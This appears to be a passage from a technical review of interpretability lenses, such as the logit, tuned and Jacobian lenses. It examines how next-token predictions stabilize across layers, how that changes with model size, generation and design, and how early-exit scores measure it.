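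Attempts to reproduce the Jacobian lens have had mixed results. Reviewers who received an advance copy of the paper built a lens for the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B, using just 25 texts, and reproduced several of the paper's main findings. But the Jacobian lens did poorly in an informal test on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million), which compared how highly it and the logit lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. It did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. At the remaining layer, the median ranks were 220 and 221.

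Size is one possible explanation, but the two tests also measured different things. The Qwen test looked for intermediate concepts and for the effects of editing them. The GPT-2 test mainly scored agreement with the next token. The Jacobian lens also came last on that measure in Sonnet 4.5, so the GPT-2 result agrees with the original paper to that extent.

Other evidence from the GPT-2 test is harder to explain this way. The Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting the tokens one to five places further on, even though that task should suit a lens that averages over later positions. Using more texts and excluding unusual early positions didn't reverse the result. However, the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves little for another lens to correct.

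Zahedi and colleagues' experiment on Gemma-3-4B, described earlier, suggests that the Jacobian lens doesn't need a 27-billion-parameter model to work, because it revealed the name of a state before the logit lens did. To separate the effect of model size from that of the test, someone would have to run both tests on several sizes of one model family.

### OmniLens and the effect of scale

Trained lenses have mostly covered small models because of their cost. A full matrix for Llama-3.3-70B, whose states have 8,192 numbers, needs about 67 million parameters for each place that it reads. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues reduced this to about one million with OmniLens, which they describe in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026). They restrict the matrix to a low-rank correction of the identity:

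A_l = I + U_l V_l

U_l is a d × 64 matrix and V_l is a 64 × d matrix. To save memory in training, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence exactly for the model's 512 most probable tokens and estimated the rest from a random sample. With these savings they trained 482 lenses for the 80-layer model, six in each layer and two more at the model's ends. The six in each layer read the residual stream and the inputs and outputs of the attention and feed-forward sublayers.

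Tests on GPT-2 small show how much two trained lenses can differ. A rank-384 lens has as many parameters as one with a full matrix in that model, and it matched the final output slightly better. But the two lenses gave the same top-1 token at only 79% of positions, averaged over the layers. With a rank-64 lens, agreement was 70%. Since each layer has its own map, differences of this size could add changes in the top-1 token from layer to layer that the model itself doesn't cause.

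The table shows how closely the lenses agreed in models of three sizes. The first two rows cover rankings of attention heads, the parallel units of an attention sublayer, by the number of toxic words among the top 50 tokens decoded from each head. The other rows cover stabilization depth on multiple-choice prompts.

| Comparison | GPT-2 small | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens and low-rank lens: rank correlation over all heads | .73 | .12 | .02 |
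| Logit lens and low-rank lens: heads shared among the top five | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Logit lens and full-rank lens: stabilization depth within one layer | 45% | 25% | – |
| Logit lens and full-rank lens: rank correlation of stabilization depth | −.08 | .24 | – |
| Low-rank lenses and full-rank lens: stabilization depth within one layer | 69–77% | 31–38% | – |

The first row is the strongest evidence that the logit lens diverges from trained lenses as models grow, but it doesn't concern next-token predictions. Pettyjohn and colleagues also note that the correlation mostly reflects inactive heads, whose ranking means little. The logit lens still identified the five most toxic heads in the 70-billion-parameter model.

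The results for stabilization depth are more directly relevant to the question, but they are mixed. The share of close matches falls with model size for both the logit lens and the trained lenses. Part of this drop comes from the difference in layer count, since one layer is a twelfth of GPT-2 small's depth but only a thirty-second of Llama-3-8B's. The rank correlation for the logit lens rises with size but stays low, so the logit lens does not reliably show an individual token's stabilization depth in either model. Two models are also too few to establish a trend.

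### What this means for comparisons of size

Comparing model sizes with the logit lens alone cannot separate differences between the models from differences in the lens's error. If the lens's top token stabilizes later in a larger model, that model may form its prediction later, or it may form it just as early but in directions that the unembedding decodes less accurately. The second explanation is plausible because in some 32-billion-parameter models a trained lens finds the final token early and the logit lens does not. The same ambiguity affects logit-lens comparisons of dense and mixture-of-experts models.

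A trained lens reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In Llama-3-8B, predictions from the full-rank lens stabilized on average four to five layers earlier than those from the low-rank lenses (about 14% of the model's depth). Lenses for larger models may also be further from their best performance when training stops. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the lenses for the early layers stopped improving after about 80 steps, but the lens for the final layer was still improving when training ended at step 250. A fair comparison would report both the stability figures and how far each lens's predictions remain from the model's output.

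Comparisons between prompts within one model are safer, because an error that is the same for every prompt largely cancels out. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained detectors on normal trajectories and tested whether they could recognize prompts containing a malicious instruction. On five classification tasks, detectors using the logit lens scored at least .995 on a scale where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect, about the same as detectors using trained lenses. With ten tasks and the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were .862 for the logit lens and .889 for the low-rank lens. A biased lens can still show that a prompt is unusual, even if it gives the wrong layer for where a prediction forms.

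### The same state in English and Chinese

The text used to fit a lens can also change its readings. He et al. fitted separate Jacobian lenses on English and Chinese texts and applied them to identical states from Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B. For one Chinese prompt about the capital of the United Kingdom, the English lens returned "London" at layer 26 of the Qwen model, while the Chinese lens returned the Chinese word for London.

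At the four layers tested in each model, the two lenses gave different top tokens for 51–80% of the 80 prompts in the Qwen model and 64–100% in the Ministral model. When He and colleagues refitted a Ministral lens on other texts in the same language, the top token differed for only 1–10% of prompts. For 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the most frequent script across the layers was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens.

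The new result shows that the language of a reading can come from the lens, which weakens a common argument about multilingual models. Gurnee and colleagues obtained English words from the middle layers while their model processed Chinese, and took this as evidence that it was working in English. Pettyjohn and colleagues saw almost no effect when they changed the training text, but their test was preliminary and compared only average divergence, which could miss changes in the top token.

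The two readings may still have the same content. To test this, He and colleagues developed Sparse Readout Prism, which breaks a token's score into parts that several tokens can share. A small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, first approximates each token's row of the unembedding as an average row plus a weighted sum of a few feature directions:

w_v ≈ μ + Σ_i z_(v,i) d_i

Here w_v is the row for token v, μ is the average row, d_i is the direction of feature i, and z_(v,i) is that feature's weight for token v. If h̃ is the state after the lens's correction and the model's normalization, feature i contributes z_(v,i) (h̃ · d_i) to the token's logit. The feature contributions, the average row's contribution and a leftover error add up exactly to the original logit.

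"London" and its Chinese translation had the same largest feature in that example. At layer 26 of the Qwen model, the two lenses gave different top tokens on 51% of prompts but the same largest feature on 75%. Across all the cases where the top tokens differed, the largest feature matched in 44% for Qwen and 60–61% for Ministral. Many of the disagreements are therefore at least partly differences of wording. A flip from a word to its translation should not count as a change of answer, and comparing features is one way to detect such flips.

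The features are only an approximation, however. For one Gemma-4 model, an unembedding rebuilt from them preserved the top token in 33% of states. They can help explain a flip, but they aren't reliable enough to replace the model's own unembedding when counting flips.

### Checks for a claim about stability

A claim that one model is more stable than another should hold with at least two different kinds of lens, such as the logit lens and a tuned lens. Two lenses trained in the same way on the same text could share an error. The logit lens needs no training text, so such text can't bias its readings toward a particular language, while the tuned lens corrects for changes of coordinates between layers. If only one lens shows a difference between the models, the cause may be how well that lens fits each model.

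Researchers should also train the lens several times with different random seeds, and ideally on different texts. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained three kinds of lens for Llama-3-8B, using three seeds for each. All nine lenses identified the same attention head as the most toxic. But when they used the lenses to choose the layer at which to insert a missing fact, the full-rank lens gave layer 22, 24 or 31, depending on the seed. They warn that stabilization depth is among the measures that take longest to settle during lens training and vary most between seeds. A difference of two or three layers between models means little if retraining the lens changes the result by as much.

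A causal intervention can test whether the model uses what the lens shows. In Llama-3-8B, Pettyjohn and colleagues ranked six types of reading point by how much toxicity the lenses detected there, and again by how much the model's toxicity fell when they subtracted the corresponding direction. The rank correlation was −.43. The lenses detected the least toxicity in the outputs of the feed-forward sublayers, but editing those outputs reduced the model's toxicity the most.

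The most direct intervention for testing stability is a swap like the one Zahedi and colleagues made between U.S. states. If a lens shows that a model has settled on "7" at layer 5, a researcher can swap "7" and "8" in the hidden state at that layer. If the output changes to "8", the later layers were relying on what the lens showed. If the model still answers "7", they were probably getting the answer from elsewhere, such as another position or another direction in the same hidden state. The researcher should also make an edit of the same size in a random direction, because any sufficiently large change can alter the output.

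## How does a prediction form, and what changes in larger models?

A model's final prediction usually becomes readable only in the second half of its layers. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, applied the logit lens to GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They found very little progress towards the final prediction before about halfway through the layers. They propose four overlapping stages. The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names, and the next ones build up information about the context. From about the middle, the layers turn that information into candidates for the next token, and the last layers remove features that add noise to the choice.

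How late a prediction forms depends on the token. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that output distributions converge at 61–90% of depth, and later for rare tokens than for common ones. The delay for rare tokens appeared in all five Pythia models tested, with both the logit lens and a tuned lens. The delay measured with the tuned lens was 0.73 to 1.25 times the delay measured with the logit lens, so a poor fit of the logit lens doesn't explain it.

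*Darkness Visible* (2026) measures how often the actual next token ranks first at different layers of a 12-layer model, using 204,800 tokens. With a tuned lens, the share is 9% after the first layer, 13% after the fifth, 30% after the ninth and 39% at the end. The layer at which a token takes the lead varies widely between prompts. After "Abraham", "Lincoln" leads from the first layer. In another prompt, "moon" overtakes "planet" at the eleventh layer, and in a prompt about the speed of light, "second" takes the lead at the twelfth.

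In the same data, the actual next token ranked first in at least one layer at 47% of positions, but in the last layer at only 39%. Later layers therefore demoted a correct top-ranked token at about 8% of positions. Some of those early correct predictions must be luck, because a lens that returns common words at most positions will sometimes be right.

### Frequent tokens first

Gupta and colleagues describe the usual way a prediction forms as "guess, then refine". They used tuned lenses on four models: the 48-layer GPT-2, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They sorted each model's vocabulary by how often its tokens occur in Wikipedia, where the ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of the text. One of those ten tokens ranked first in more than 75% of cases after the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, compared with about a third in the final output.

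Later layers replaced most of these early predictions, roughly 60–80% overall by Gupta and colleagues' estimate. When the first layer predicted one of the ten most frequent tokens, the final prediction was different almost 80% of the time. For tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent, the figure was close to 100%. Gupta and colleagues argue that a common word is the best guess available to early layers, which have gathered little context and cannot yet use the knowledge stored in the middle layers.

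Training could also have biased the tuned lens towards common tokens, because those tokens dominate its training loss. Gupta and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this:

- The lenses for all layers have the same training objective, but common tokens dominate only the early readings.
- Averaged over many prompts, the tuned lens gave common tokens about the same probability at each layer as the final output did. The logit lens gave them far too little.
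- They retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers.

These checks make a simple bias unlikely, but an early state might still contain almost no information about the next token. The lens would have to return a distribution anyway, and the one that minimizes its loss is close to the model's average output, in which common tokens rank first. The lens's output would then look like a guess even though nothing in the state favoured "the". The average probabilities would also match the final ones, as they did in the second check. The retraining result is harder to explain this way, but it concerns a single token.

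The logit lens doesn't show the early preference for frequent tokens. Its top predictions in the early layers are mostly tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to its failure to decode those layers. The difference could come from the tuned lens's learned constant, since removing it made the two lenses almost agree in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The evidence that later layers usually replace early top tokens is therefore stronger than the evidence that the model itself initially predicts frequent ones.

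### From possible answers to one answer

Flips in later layers are more informative, because they are often between plausible answers. On multiple-choice questions, Gupta and colleagues found that the valid options, such as A, B, C and D, usually reached the top ranks within the first half of the model. The later layers then determined which one ranked first. In Pythia-6.9B the leading letter kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. In sentiment labeling, "positive" led on average until the last layer. These preferences for one option were strongest in the 48-layer GPT-2, the smallest of the four models.

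They confirmed the two steps without a lens. They copied a model's state at the answer position while it processed a sentiment question, then inserted that state at the same layer while the model processed an exam question. The model still answered with a letter when the insertion was in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was in a later one, so by that later layer the state already determined the set of possible answers. The tuned lens located this change correctly in three models but placed it too late in Llama-3-8B.

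The depth a token needs also depends on what comes before it. When Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, correctly recalled a three-token fact, the first token became the top prediction at about layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Once a model has written "New York", it needs few layers to predict "City". The gap between function words and content words is about as large, with articles and prepositions first becoming the top prediction at around layer 5, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20.

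### Lower ranks settle later

After the top-1 token stabilizes, the lower-ranked tokens tend to stabilize in order of rank. Lioubashevski and colleagues found this order, on average, across the top five ranks when they ran the 48-layer GPT-2 on 60,000 tokens of news text. There were many exceptions, but the tendency was stronger than in any of 1,000 random reshufflings of the layers.

They interpret this as a series of separate tasks, in which the model fixes one rank before moving on to the next. In their main test, the model predicted "artist" after two different words in the same text. The prediction stabilized at layer 25 after "wanted" and at layer 40 after "the". When they inserted the layer-25 state from "wanted" into the run for "the", the prediction after "the" stabilized at layer 26. States from layers before the prediction stabilized almost never had this effect.

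This result can be explained without a switch between tasks. The inserted state came from a run in which "artist" stayed the top prediction through all the remaining layers. Those same layers then processed the state again, with much the same text as context, so "artist" should stay the top prediction. Likewise, a state from before layer 25 should go through its remaining flips.

The order also appeared, down to the fourth rank, in an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Lioubashevski and colleagues conclude that it comes from the transformer design. A statistical effect could contribute. Among thousands of random scores, the gap between the highest and second highest is usually wider than the next, and the gaps keep narrowing further down. A small change in a late layer is then more likely to swap the fourth and fifth tokens than the first and second.

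In the trained model, the stability of a lower-ranked token gives some information about whether it is correct. When the top token was wrong, the second-ranked token was correct in 32% of cases if it had been fixed for at least seven layers, and in 17% if it was determined only at the last layer. An early exit at the stabilization depth would preserve the top token but could change the ranks below it, which matters when software samples from several candidates.

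### Three phases in eight models

The most direct evidence on size comes from *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026). They used the same training text and settings to train tuned lenses for eight dense models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and the Allen Institute's OLMo2 families. They measured how the lens's correction changes from layer to layer, rather than counting changes in the top token.

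The tuned lens's matrix A_l equals I + C_l, where I is the identity matrix and C_l is the correction. For each layer, Lombardo and colleagues found the k directions in which C_l alters the state most strongly, with k set to 5, 10 or 15% of the state's width. These directions span a subspace, just as two directions span a plane. They then compared the subspaces of neighbouring layers:

similarity_l = (cos θ_1 + cos θ_2 + … + cos θ_k) / k

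Here θ_1 is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. θ_2 is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to that pair, and so on. Two planes in ordinary space that meet at 60 degrees share a line, so their angles are 0 and 60 degrees and their similarity is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. Identical subspaces have a similarity of 1, and fully perpendicular ones have a similarity of 0.

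In all eight models, the similarity rose over the early layers, stayed nearly level and then fell, so Lombardo and colleagues divided each model into three phases. The table gives the average length of each phase and the share of additional layers that goes to it as a family's models get deeper. The last column gives the share of positions at which the logit lens already returns the final token.

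| Phase | Average share of depth | Growth per added layer, Qwen2.5 | Growth per added layer, OLMo2 | Logit lens matches final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 19.8% | 0.11 | 0.26 | about 1% |
| Middle | 59.0% | 0.89 | 0.62 | 3–10% |
| Last | 21.2% | 0.00 | 0.11 | 30–50% |

In the first phase, the states spread out over more directions, and the trained lens finds the final token among several candidates. That token already ranks first after layer 1 at about 20% of positions according to one part of the paper, and 28–33% according to another. In the middle phase, the states stop spreading out and the trained lens's match rate rises to about 56%, but the logit lens still misses nearly all of this. In the last phase, the layers make changes up to ten times as large, in fewer directions. These changes align the prediction with the unembedding, so the logit lens can read it.

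Lombardo and colleagues conclude that deeper models use most of their extra layers to narrow down the candidates. The growth rates support this, especially for Qwen2.5, where almost nine tenths of the added layers are in the middle phase. Compared with a 28-layer Qwen2.5 model, a 64-layer one would have about 32 more layers in the middle phase, four more in the first and no more in the last.

The procedure that defines the phases always places one boundary in each half of the model, so it would divide any curve into three. The division is reasonable because the similarity rises and falls smoothly, and the boundaries moved little with other values of k, but neither fact proves that the model works in three distinct steps. The subspace consists of the directions that the lens corrects most, which may not be the ones that matter most for the prediction. Near the output, the lens has little left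 to correct, so its strongest corrections may become partly arbitrary, which alone could lower the similarity in the last phase.

The claim that the first phase "seeds" the candidates is also less well supported than the growth rates. An early match rate of 20–33% is consistent with the finding that later layers replace 60–80% of early guesses, and many of the guesses that remain are common words. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens alone would account for early matches at roughly 15% of positions. Lombardo and colleagues did not intervene on the models to test what the phases do, and they leave mixture-of-experts models to future work.

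### Does a deeper model do the same work in smaller steps?

Csordás and colleagues offer a different account of what extra layers do. They do find that a deeper model seems to spread the same computation over more layers, but their comparison rests on one pair of models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-14B. For each of their linear maps between the two models' layers, they measured the error relative to the size of the larger model's state:

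error = ‖h_l − f(h_m)‖ / ‖h_l‖

In this formula, h_l is a state in the larger model, h_m is the smaller model's state for the same text, and f is the linear map between those two layers. The best matches lay along a diagonal, running from the first layers of both models to the last. If the larger model used its extra layers for new computation, some of its states should have been hard to predict from any layer of the smaller one. Csordás and colleagues describe the larger model as more likely a "stretched out" version of the smaller.

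Proportional stretching would keep each phase's share of depth constant. The growth rates that Lombardo and colleagues found would not, at least for Qwen2.5. To see how large the difference is, take a 28-layer model with phases of 6, 16 and 6 layers, close to the average shares, and extend it to 48 layers, the depth of Qwen2.5-14B:

| How the model grows to 48 layers | First phase | Middle phase | Last phase |
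|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 10.3 | 27.4 | 10.3 |
| At the Qwen2.5 rates | 8.2 | 33.8 | 6.0 |
| At the OLMo2 rates | 11.2 | 28.4 | 8.2 |

At the OLMo2 rates, growth is close to proportional, so the two accounts barely conflict. They do conflict at the Qwen2.5 rates, but the boundaries move by only about two and four layers out of 48, and a broad diagonal pattern could easily hide shifts of that size. The accounts would differ more in much deeper models, but nobody has yet trained the linear maps for those.

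They also describe different things. A linear map can succeed because two models contain similar information at the same relative depth, even if they computed it differently. The lens corrections show how that information relates to the output. Both accounts are compatible with a deeper model that uses the same kinds of steps but needs more layers to select among the candidates.

Other experiments by Csordás and colleagues support this combined reading. In Llama-3.1-70B, layers in the second half changed the residual stream less than those in the first. Skipping a second-half layer had little effect on the work of later layers or on later tokens, but it did affect the current prediction. The logit lens output also began to approach the final output at about the midpoint. Much of the second half therefore appears to refine the distribution for the next token. In Qwen3-32B, however, late layers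 contributed more than early ones.

Smaller steps should also make each layer less critical, and Lad and colleagues found some evidence of this. Deleting a layer or swapping two neighbouring layers left 72–95% of the original prediction accuracy intact, except at the first layer, where the damage was severe. Models with more layers were more robust. Depth may not be the only cause, because the deepest models in their comparison belong to the GPT-2 family, which has fewer parameters per layer and was trained with dropout, a method that encourages redundancy.

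### Easy and hard problems

If larger models spend more layers choosing a prediction, they might also finish sooner when the choice is easy. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* with short stories about families. Each story gives a chain of two to ten relationships and ends just before the word for how two people are related, such as "grandson". The answer is always a single token, so the model has to produce it in one run through its layers. They used the logit lens on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

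Words for family relations became readable about two thirds of the way through every model. The exact depth differed between model families but was fairly consistent within most of them, which is evidence against a general tendency for larger models to settle earlier. The effect of difficulty did change with size. In most smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long chains, but in the largest ones, including Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it began to rise several layers earlier for short chains.

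This difference may arise because the smaller models performed poorly at every chain length. If a model rarely finds the answer, its results cannot show that it finds easy answers early. The result also differs from that of Csordás and colleagues, who found no link between difficulty and depth in Llama and Qwen models. However, they averaged over all the tokens of longer answers, so many easy tokens could have hidden a delay at the decisive one.

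The layers near the output did not always improve the answer. Phi-4-Reasoning ranked the correct relation first in up to 50% of the ten-step stories at intermediate layers, but in only 10% at the last layer, where a blank line of underscores often replaced it. Curth and colleagues suggest that the model expected a different prompt format. A late flip can therefore reflect the form of the answer, even when the content was already correct.

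### Answer readings at 7 and 32 billion parameters

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared Qwen2.5 models with versions that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. The logit lens showed that the probability of the correct answer stayed near chance in the early layers, rose through the middle layers and often jumped near the end. Reasoning training strengthened the late rise at 32 billion parameters but made much less difference at 7 billion. This suggests that the reasoning-trained 32B model's answer forms in later layers.

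However, the pattern depended on the task. In that model, the correct answer's probability was 65,600 times higher at the last layer than at the first on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but lower on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge.

To test whether the models use what the lens shows, Li and colleagues edited the state along the answer token's direction in the unembedding, d, scaled to length 1:

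edited h = h − α (h · d) d

With α = 1, this removes the answer direction from the state. They also tried strengths of 3, 5 and 10, and reported results for the one that changed the answer's probability most. The table gives the share of problems on which the final answer changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse. ProsQA is a set of planning problems on graphs, and "R1" marks the reasoning-trained versions.

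| Model and task | Edit at 50% of depth | 75% | 86% | 93–97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 7% | 7% | 23% | 18% |
| R1 7B, MATH-500 | 12% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MATH-500 | 25% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| R1 32B, MATH-500 | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ProsQA | 8% | 5% | 8% | 8% |
| R1 7B, ProsQA | 38% | 25% | 27% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, ProsQA | 15% | 10% | 30% | 25% |
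| R1 32B, ProsQA | 10% | 25% | 55% | 30% |

The highest value, 55%, is consistent with a late decision in the reasoning-trained 32B model. But it represents 11 of 20 problems, and on MATH-500 the same model was most sensitive to edits at half its depth. On that test, the 32B models were most sensitive at an earlier point than Qwen2.5-7B. On a third test, of graduate-level science questions, no edit changed more than 10% of answers. Averaged over all three tasks and four depths, the edits changed correctness on about 19% of problems in the reasoning-trained 32B model and 14% in its 7B counterpart. With only 20 problems per task at 32B, this is weak evidence that the larger model is more sensitive.

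The stronger edits do more than remove the answer. At α = 10, the edit reverses the component along d and makes it nine times as large. In some ProsQA examples from the 32B model, the output then collapsed into repeated fragments of the answer word. So correctness can change because the edit damages the state, not just because it removes the answer. These results show that the answer direction can matter at either size, but they don't establish that larger models generally form predictions later.

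### What "more stable" could mean

The claim that larger models are more stable could mean that their top token flips less often, but none of these studies counts flips in models of different sizes. Wei and colleagues' early-exit score rises with model size, but it measures the similarity of logits, and two layers with very similar logits can have different top tokens. Smaller steps between layers would not show that the top token flips less often either, since the total number of flips can stay the same.

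It could also mean that larger models stabilize at an earlier relative depth. Researchers have measured this only indirectly, and the answer depends on the lens. If the last phase took six layers regardless of model depth, in line with the Qwen2.5 growth rates, it would begin 79% of the way through a 28-layer model and 91% of the way through a 64-layer one. Since the logit lens can decode little before that phase, the deeper model would appear to stabilize at a later relative depth, even if a trained lens could decode its answer just as early. Lenses also disagree more in larger models, which makes the comparison harder.

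The third meaning is that larger models spend more layers choosing among candidates. Lombardo and colleagues measured this one and found consistent results in two families of dense models. It concerns the number of layers more than the number of parameters. Spending more layers on the choice doesn't necessarily make the prediction more stable. One candidate could stay in front while its lead grows, or the lead could pass back and forth between several candidates. Counting flips within the middle phase, for the same tokens in each of the eight models, would show which happens.

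## How do model generations, sizes and designs compare?

The broadest comparison of open-weight models comes from research on early exit, or stopping a model at an intermediate layer. Wei and colleagues scored how suitable early exit is for 19 models, including Llama 2, Qwen2, gpt-oss-20b and the Mamba models, which don't use attention. They conclude that early exit suits newer models less, larger models more, and dense models better than mixture-of-experts models. The evidence for these conclusions is uneven, and the comparison of dense and mixture-of-experts models is based on only one pair of models.

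### Early exit as a test of stability

*LayerSkip* (2024) points out that reading a layer with the logit lens gives the same token as exiting there. If a model's top-1 token stabilizes at layer 20 of 32, software can skip the last 12 layers without changing the text. But if the token changes again at layer 30, exiting at layer 20 produces a different token, and everything after it may change too. The accuracy lost to early exit, for a given saving of computation, therefore measures the effect of instability.

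In an example from *LayerSkip*, a Llama 1 model with 7 billion parameters first predicted "range" at layer 7, switched to other tokens between layers 22 and 26, and then predicted "range" again in all remaining layers. Exiting at layer 24 would therefore have given the wrong token, even though the model had already predicted the right one at layer 7.

In practice, early exit also leaves gaps in the data that attention needs, even when predictions are stable. The attention sublayer in each layer reads vectors, called keys and values, that the same layer stored for earlier tokens. Shen and Zou (2026) explain in *River-LLM* that a token that exits at layer 20 leaves no keys or values in the later layers, so the next token that needs those layers lacks part of its context. Recomputing the missing vectors uses up much of the time saved. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by running the whole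 model at every step and choosing the exit layer afterwards, so their results depend only on the predictions.

### How the score works

Wei and colleagues took 100 prompts from each of four tests: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and HumanEval (programming). The models always wrote their most probable token. For each layer l of a model with L layers, the early-exit adaptability score combines the share of layers that an exit would skip, w_l, with the similarity between that layer's output and the final one:

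w_l = (L − l) / L

s_l = (1 + similarity_l) / 2

A_l = s_l^α · w_l^(1−α)

Similarity is the cosine similarity of the logits, which the second line rescales from [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much similarity counts relative to skipping. A model's score is the average of A_l over all layers except the last.

The six-layer example from earlier illustrates the calculation with α = 0.5. At layer 3, the cosine similarity was .96, so s_3 is .98. An exit there skips half the layers, so A_3 is √(.98 × .5) = .70. Layer 4, where the wrong answer "8" leads, gets √(.845 × .333) = .53. Layer 5, where the final answer "7" has returned for good, gets only .41 because an exit there skips only one layer. A layer can therefore score well while predicting the wrong token.

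Wei and colleagues do not state which α they used, but it must have been at least about 0.3. With a smaller α, even a model that matched its final output perfectly at every layer would score below the 0.59 published for gpt-oss-20b.

A middling score means little, whatever the value of α. With α = 0.5, a model whose layers all had zero similarity with the last would still score about 0.47, the product of √0.5 (0.71) and the average of √w_l over the layers (about 0.67). Perfect similarity at every layer would give 0.67. For a deep model, the zero-similarity score is 0.5^α / (2 − α), which stays between 0.47 and 0.50 for every α from 0 to 1. The six models in the main comparison score between 0.36 and 0.59, and 11 of all 19 score below 0.47, so at least some layers in each of those 11 must have logits with negative similarity to the final ones.

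### Newer generations

The table gives ten of the scores. To make them easier to interpret, the last column shows the cosine similarity that would produce each score if that similarity were the same at every layer and α were 0.5.

| Model | Design | Score | Equivalent constant similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | dense | 0.52 | 0.2 |
| Llama3-8B | dense | 0.46 | −0.1 |
| Llama3-8B trained for early exit | dense | 0.54 | 0.3 |
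| Llama 4 Scout | mixture of experts | 0.47 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | dense | 0.36 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | dense | 0.41 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | dense | 0.51 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | mixture of experts | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| Mamba1-130M | state-space | 0.35 | −0.5 |
| Mamba2-7B | state-space | 0.48 | 0.0 |

Llama3-8B's score rises by 0.08 when researchers train it for early exit, as it should. Among models on the full list without such training, every model later than Llama2-7B scores below it, except gpt-oss-20b. Wei and colleagues interpret this as a general decline and attribute it to better training that leaves fewer redundant layers. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, up from 2 trillion for Llama 2.

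There is little sign of the decline within model families. The Llama values drop once, between the second and third generations, and then stay between 0.44 and 0.47. The Qwen values rise with each generation, from 0.36 to 0.41 to 0.51. Starting the comparison from Qwen2-7B instead of Llama2-7B would have shown an improvement.

The models differ more clearly in their layer-by-layer curves. In Llama2-7B, similarity to the final layer rises early and smoothly. In Llama3-8B and the Qwen models, it stays fairly low through most of the layers and climbs steeply near the end. This late climb doesn't prove that the prediction forms late, because Wei and colleagues used no trained lens. The last layers may only be converting an existing prediction into a form that the unembedding can read, as in the last of the three phases described earlier.

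Trained readouts show how large this effect can be. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) attached small output heads to intermediate layers of Mistral 7B, a 32-layer dense model, and trained them to predict the next token. The table compares these heads with the model's own output head, which gives the same reading as the logit lens.

| Block after which the model exits | Own output head agrees with full model | Trained head agrees with full model |
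|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5.5% | 30.2% |
| 23 | 19.6% | 40.4% |
| 27 | 33.7% | 49.4% |

At block 15, predictions from the logit lens match the model's final predictions less than a fifth as often as those from a trained head. Even with a trained head, half the predictions at block 27 differ from the final ones. These heads were trained on only about 8,000 tokens, and further training on more data raised the agreement to 35–53% across three models.

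### Larger models

In the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Llama 4 families, the score rose with model size in most cases. Wei and colleagues suggest that extra layers and parameters create redundancy, and that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes each layer of the small model do more work. They consider early exit most promising for dense models with more than 20 billion parameters.

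The higher scores don't show that larger models settle on a token earlier, because layers with similar logits can have different top tokens. So they don't necessarily conflict with the Qwen2.5 growth rates in the previous section, which imply that the logit lens starts working at a later relative depth in deeper models.

Small models can also have more room for early exit than their logit-lens readings suggest. Shen and Zou gave Llama 3.2 1B pre-trained exit layers, each a full transformer layer instead of a simple readout. For each token of its GSM8K answers, they looked for the earliest exit that gave the same prediction as the whole model. Stopping each token at its own best layer would make the model up to 3.3 times as fast and lower its accuracy by 6%. This estimate ignores the missing keys and values from skipped layers. The result shows that a one-billion-parameter model can reach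 many of its final tokens with far less computation, but not that the original model had already settled on those tokens, because an added transformer layer can compute something new.

### Further training

Wei and colleagues also compared checkpoints from the training of Pythia-12B, a dense model. In early checkpoints, similarity to the final layer rose almost linearly with depth. In the last checkpoint, after 143,000 steps, similarity stayed low across a long stretch of middle layers and rose near the final layer. *Layer by Layer* (2025) reported a related pattern in Pythia models using other measures. The middle layers changed most during training, and the earliest layers changed little after the initial phase.

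Some of the agreement early in training may be trivial. A barely trained layer's input and output will be similar if the layer adds little to the residual stream, or adds nearly the same thing for every token. Similarity then falls over training partly because layers start to do useful work. Stability is therefore not good in itself, since a model can be stable because it computes little.

Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, also delays agreement with the final layer. Wei and colleagues found this by comparing a base version of Qwen3-4B with a tuned one. *The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) tested this more thoroughly on six pairs of base and tuned models. Five pairs are dense models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the sixth is DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model.

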